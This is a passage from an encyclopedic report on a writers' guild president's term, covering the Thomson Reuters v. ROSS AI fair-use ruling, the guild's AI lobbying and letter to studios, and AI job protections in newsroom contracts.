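On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, an AI company that had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw. It was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

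The dispute was over Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judge's opinion. ROSS hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The memo writers used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The lower court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

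The appeals court agreed. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." The headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete with their owner.

The ruling helps Cullen's argument less than the result suggests. Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system was not generative, because it only returned passages from existing opinions. A script generator creates new text, and a court could find this different enough from copying to count as fair use. But a company that trained a model on scripts to sell scripts would compete with the writers it had copied, much as ROSS competed with Westlaw. The decision also does not bind federal courts in California or New York, where much of the industry works.

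Advocates disagreed about the decision. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, and saw the decision as a warning to the companies that authors and publishers are suing. Authors Alliance (2026) argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court had damaged fair use and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

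On November 26, 2025, about two months after Cullen's presidency ended, the WGAE joined the WGAW, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and others in a brief for the winning side, Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The WGAE said the lower court had decided that training AI on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use. That overstates the ruling, which concerned one search tool that competed with the material it had copied.

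Assessing Cullen's other accusation, that AI produces "something similar," would require comparing a particular AI script with a particular writer's work. Copyright protects the way a writer expresses an idea, but not the idea itself, the genre or the style. An AI police drama could remind viewers of *Law & Order* without infringing copyright. Cullen gave no example of a script that AI had copied.

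Even a clear ruling against AI companies might not bring writers any money. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so they would decide whether to sue or sell a license. Writers would have to rely on the rights they had kept, or on whatever payment the guild could negotiate after receiving notice of a license.

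## Her term as president, 2023–2025

The WGAE president has one vote on a council of 25, which has 20 ordinary members and five officers. Under WGA East's *Constitution* (2022), the president chairs council meetings, can call special ones, and performs other duties the council assigns. The council sets policy on legislation, appoints committees, controls the guild's money, and hires and fires the executive director. The director manages the staff, runs the daily business and takes part in contract negotiations. According to WGA East's *Council Elections 101* (2026), the council usually meets once a month for one to three hours, and members' other council work depends on their own priorities. A guild announcement that quotes Cullen therefore shows what she defended in public, but seldom who came up with the policy or negotiated it.

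The council soon had to find a new executive director because Lowell Peterson, who had held the post during the strike, was leaving when his contract ended on November 15, 2023. The guild announced his departure the day after writers ratified the MBA, according to TheWrap's *WGA East Exec Director Lowell Peterson Steps Down After Writers Strike Ends*. Geoff Betts, the head of contract enforcement, filled in as executive director.

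On February 26, 2024, the council chose Sam Wheeler as executive director, and he started on April 1. He came from the American Guild of Musical Artists, a union for opera singers and dancers, where he had negotiated for workers at the Metropolitan Opera and helped revise the union's constitution. In WGA East's *Sam Wheeler Named New Executive Director* (2024), Cullen called him "a transformative leader" and said that his strategic vision had impressed the search committee and the council.

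### Lobbying on AI

On March 28, 2024, the WGAE wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who was preparing a plan for AI legislation. The WGAW and two unions with many members in news, the NewsGuild and the National Association of Broadcast Employees and Technicians, also signed. According to WGA East's *Unions Call on Congress to Ensure Journalists, Film and TV Writers* (2024), the unions said Congress should stop AI from replacing journalists and creative workers or replicating their work without consent or fair pay, prevent employers from using it to monitor staff, protect people's voices, likenesses, performances and writing, and guarantee unions the right to bargain over AI at work.

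The first request applied to writers "whether or not they own the copyrights to their work." Employers usually own the copyright in both news articles and scripts, so a law that only strengthened copyright would have left the decisions to employers.

Speaking for the WGAE in the announcement, Cullen called AI an "existential threat" to writers and asked for "strong legal guardrails" to keep companies from abusing "this tool." As in her radio interview during the strike, she objected to what companies might do with AI but did not rule out other uses. In May, Schumer and three other senators published their roadmap, which asked Senate committees to consider legislation. The guild's list of its work on AI includes the letter but no law that resulted from it.

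A month after the letter, on April 30, Cullen and the guild's director of communications and policy attended a White House meeting on AI and workers' rights. According to the WGAE, the other participants included Acting Labor Secretary Julie Su, senior officials, several unions and the leading AI companies. The White House (2023) had listed Peterson, the guild's executive director, among the participants in a similar earlier session with union leaders.

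The meeting was about how best to introduce AI into workplaces, according to CWA (2024), a statement by the Communications Workers of America. Sylvia Ramos, that union's chief of staff, argued for consulting workers early and for protecting contractors as well as direct employees. Neither union's account records what Cullen said. About two weeks later, the Labor Department published voluntary principles for employers that use AI. President Biden had ordered the principles the previous October, so they are poor evidence that the meeting changed anything.

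The council also created an AI Task Force with members from all three of the guild's sectors. It meets monthly to study how AI affects their work and to propose responses. The guild's web page on AI lists Cullen as the contact for people who want to join, which suggests that she helped with recruitment. The task force's known co-chairs are two other screenwriters: Larry J. Cohen, who held the role by May 2025, and Sarah Montana, whom Beer (2025) named as the second co-chair that November in *WGAE AI Task Force Roundtable*.

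The Task Force's known public work consists mainly of discussions. Cohen moderated an online panel on May 19 about AI's "limitations and liabilities," which WGA East advertised in *Discussing Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His guests were Aiha Nguyen, who studies labor at the research institute Data & Society, and Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry. An hour-long podcast followed in November, after Cullen left office.

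In October 2023 the guild filed joint comments with the WGAW in the US Copyright Office's inquiry into AI, and more than 500 members of the two guilds sent their own. It also endorsed several bills in Congress. Adam Schiff's bill would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data. Peter Welch's TRAIN Act would let rights holders, including writers with separated rights, subpoena a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that it had copied their work. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. This would help writers, who can rarely tell from outside whether a company has used a particular script. The guild does not say whether the Task Force, Cullen or the staff proposed endorsing any of the bills.

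### The letter to the studios

In December 2024 the WGAE and the WGAW put pressure on the studios in response to an article in *The Atlantic* about OpenSubtitles, a collection of subtitles with dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Salesforce were among the companies that had reportedly used it to train AI. The collection did not include the scripts themselves, but subtitles contain much of what a screenwriter writes.

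The WGAE's council and the WGAW's board wrote jointly to the heads of Amazon MGM Studios, Disney, NBCUniversal, Netflix, Paramount Global, Sony and Warner Bros. Discovery. The guilds accused the studios of having "done nothing to stop this theft" and urged them to sue any company that had trained AI on members' work. TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies* published the full text of the letter.

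The guilds argued that the MBA required the studios to act. Writers with separated rights in an original work keep any rights the contract does not give the studio, and the guilds said these included the right to use the work for AI training. Under Article 50 of the MBA, the studios hold such reserved rights "in trust." The guilds concluded that the studios had a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in the writers' interest) to protect those rights against AI companies.

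Even if this reading is correct, it helps only some of the writers whose dialogue was in the collection. A writer on a long-running series who uses characters someone else created usually has few or no separated rights in an episode.

The guilds repeated Cullen's accusation from the strike when they wrote in a letter that AI companies were selling services that "plagiarize stolen works." But the council sent the letter collectively, and the WGAW's president, Meredith Stiehm, defended it in an interview, calling the studios "negligent."

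Warner Bros. Discovery and Paramount declined to comment, according to mxdwn. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued the AI image company Midjourney, and Warner Bros. Discovery did the same in September. These were the Hollywood studios' first big AI lawsuits, but they concerned pictures of famous characters and did not address the guilds' complaint about the use of dialogue to train language models.

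Written By, the WGAW's magazine, reported that the guild had met separately with every major studio to discuss AI and had found no evidence that any of them was generating scripts with AI or giving writers AI material to work on. The cheap rewrites Cullen had warned about in 2023 had apparently not become common, though the guild depended on studios and members for its information.

### AI in the newsrooms

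The MBA's AI terms did not cover the guild's journalists, who had to win their own from each employer. Journalists also have a different problem because an employer can publish AI articles without hiring anyone to rewrite them, and errors in those articles damage the reputation of everyone who works there.

More than 1,000 WGAE members signed a petition to digital media companies about AI. The guild includes the petition in a list of its actions on AI but gives no date. According to TVNewsCheck, the signers cited an error-filled AI story about Star Wars on Gizmodo and corrections to AI articles on CNET, both of which had staff in the guild. They wanted employers to consult journalists before introducing AI, to promise publicly never to replace a person with it, and to negotiate at once rather than wait for the next contract. The signers included the actress and writer Natasha Lyonne, the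 director Adam McKay and Tom Fontana, who later succeeded Cullen as president. Sara David, the guild's vice president for online media, spoke for the petition.

Some employers kept publishing AI-generated articles. In early 2025, staff at G/O Media, Gizmodo's former owner, pointed out that the company's business site, Quartz, was running AI-generated articles assembled from other outlets' reporting, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*. The magazine also cited research by Mike Ananny and Jake Karr, who found that many news workers thought their managers were too enthusiastic about AI and distrusted them for being secretive about it.

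The guild got its strongest reported promise on AI from ABC News, where 150 members had a new three-year contract by January 28, 2025. The company agreed not to lay off any current staff employees because of generative AI. According to WGA East (2025), it also had to give at least three weeks' notice before introducing a system that employees might have to use, bargain over the effects, and meet with the guild twice a year. The layoff clause comes close to the petition's demand that employers never replace a person with AI, but it doesn't cover future hires, so ABC could let AI take over jobs as people left.

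Cullen said of the contract that members and staff had "fought hard" for it. She did not claim to have negotiated it herself.

CBS made a weaker promise. Its contract lets it lay off staff because of AI if it pays them more severance, according to WGA East's *WGA Members at CBS News Ratify New Union Contract* (2025). The company also agreed to cover the cost of legal claims against members who use AI on assignment and follow its policies. CBS's online journalists won the same severance terms in their first contract that July, according to WGA East's *WGAE Members at CBS News Digital Ratify First Union Contract* (2025).

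| Newsroom | Ratified | Members | Protection against losing a job to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | January 2025 | 150 | No layoffs of current staff |
| CBS News | April 2025 | More than 270 | 1.5 times normal severance for current staff |
| CBS News Digital | July 2025 | 46 | 1.5 times normal severance |

Normal severance at CBS News Digital is two weeks' pay for each year of service, with a minimum of eight weeks. Someone with ten years there would receive 30 weeks' pay instead of 20 after losing a job to AI. That makes replacing people more expensive, but a company that expected to save several years of salary could still afford it. Beth Godvik, a CBS newsroom union steward who had become the guild's vice president for broadcast news, spoke for the guild on both CBS contracts.

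After Cullen's term, the 60 members at the streaming channel CBS News 24/7 won the right to keep their names off work that involved AI, according to WGA East (2026).

### Layoffs, animation and press freedom

All these job protections apply only when AI is the reason for a layoff, and during Cullen's term employers usually had other reasons. In September 2024, CBS laid off 12 WGAE members in Chicago and at CBS News 24/7. The guild called the layoffs "shameful" in a statement (WGA East, 2024). The following February, nearly 30 people lost their jobs at HuffPost, most of them guild members. Management said the cuts were financially necessary. The union replied in WGA East's *HuffPost Union Statement on Layoffs* (2025) that the site had just had a year of record traffic, and that managers had refused to share data or consider other savings. Neither statement quoted Cullen. The HuffPost dispute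 shows how hard an AI clause could be to enforce, since a company that won't share its financial data can blame its finances for almost any layoff.

During 2024 negotiations at WNET, New York's public television station, managers dropped two proposals that threatened jobs, the WGA reported. One would have let them replace three-quarters of staff employees with people hired by the day, and the other would have let them give far more of the bargaining unit's work to nonunion employees. Cullen said she was proud that members had "held strong for the contract they needed."

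She spoke more ambitiously about animation, much of which the writers' guilds did not cover. In April 2024, writers for Sesame Workshop, which makes *Sesame Street*, reached a deal that extended their contract to animated titles and to videos on TikTok and YouTube. Of the 35 workers, 28 voted for it and seven abstained. In a statement carried by IMDb, Cullen called the gains "an important step in organizing animation."

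In December, 95 writers for PBS stations won minimum pay, health and pension contributions, and residuals for animation. They had authorized a strike, and more than 200 animation writers had pledged not to cross a picket line. PBS also accepted the AI terms of the 2023 MBA. In WGA East's *PBS Writers Ratify Groundbreaking New Deal* (2024), Cullen stressed that the contract covered animation writers for the first time and that people who both wrote and produced would receive separate pay for each job. These groups of workers were small, but their contracts are better evidence of progress than the letters to Congress and the studios, because contracts bind employers.

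Cullen also continued her earlier work on inclusion. Her official WGA East biography for 2023–24 still listed her as co-chair of the inclusion committee and as the person running the writers' databases.

Her comments on the press dealt mainly with protection at work. After the ABC vote, she said, "A union contract is the only thing that ensures that protection." Labor law also protects employees, so "only" goes too far, but no general statute gives journalists three weeks' warning about new software.

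In August 2025, more than 2,300 of the guilds' members signed an open letter accusing President Trump of an "authoritarian assault" on free speech. They objected to his lawsuits against news organizations, the removal of federal funding for public broadcasting, and Paramount's $16 million settlement with him over *60 Minutes*. WGA East's announcement of the letter, *Tony Gilroy, Spike Lee, Ilana Glazer, Adam McKay, Liz Meriwether and More* (2025), does not mention Cullen.

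### Tom Fontana's election

On September 18, 2025, the guild announced that members had elected Tom Fontana to succeed her. Fontana, who created the prison drama *Oz*, had been a vice president of the guild and served on its negotiating committees. In his election statement, *Candidate for President*, he listed AI first among coming difficulties, along with copyright infringement and shrinking opportunities. He admitted that the guild "can't create jobs," but said it could protect writers' incomes through negotiation, retraining and tax rebates for production. Cullen and her predecessor, Michael Winship, both endorsed him.

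Turnout was 14 percent among screenwriters, 7 percent among broadcast journalists and 5 percent among online journalists, according to WGA East's *2025 WGAE Council Elections Results* (2025). That works out to about 800 of 7,580 eligible members. All three turnout rates were lower than in 2023, during the strike. The studios' alliance, the AMPTP, congratulated Fontana and said it hoped to work with him toward "greater stability and fairness" in the industry.

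Both co-chairs of the AI Task Force had seats on the new council, but Cullen did not. Reliable sources do not explain why she left office or report what she has worked on since.
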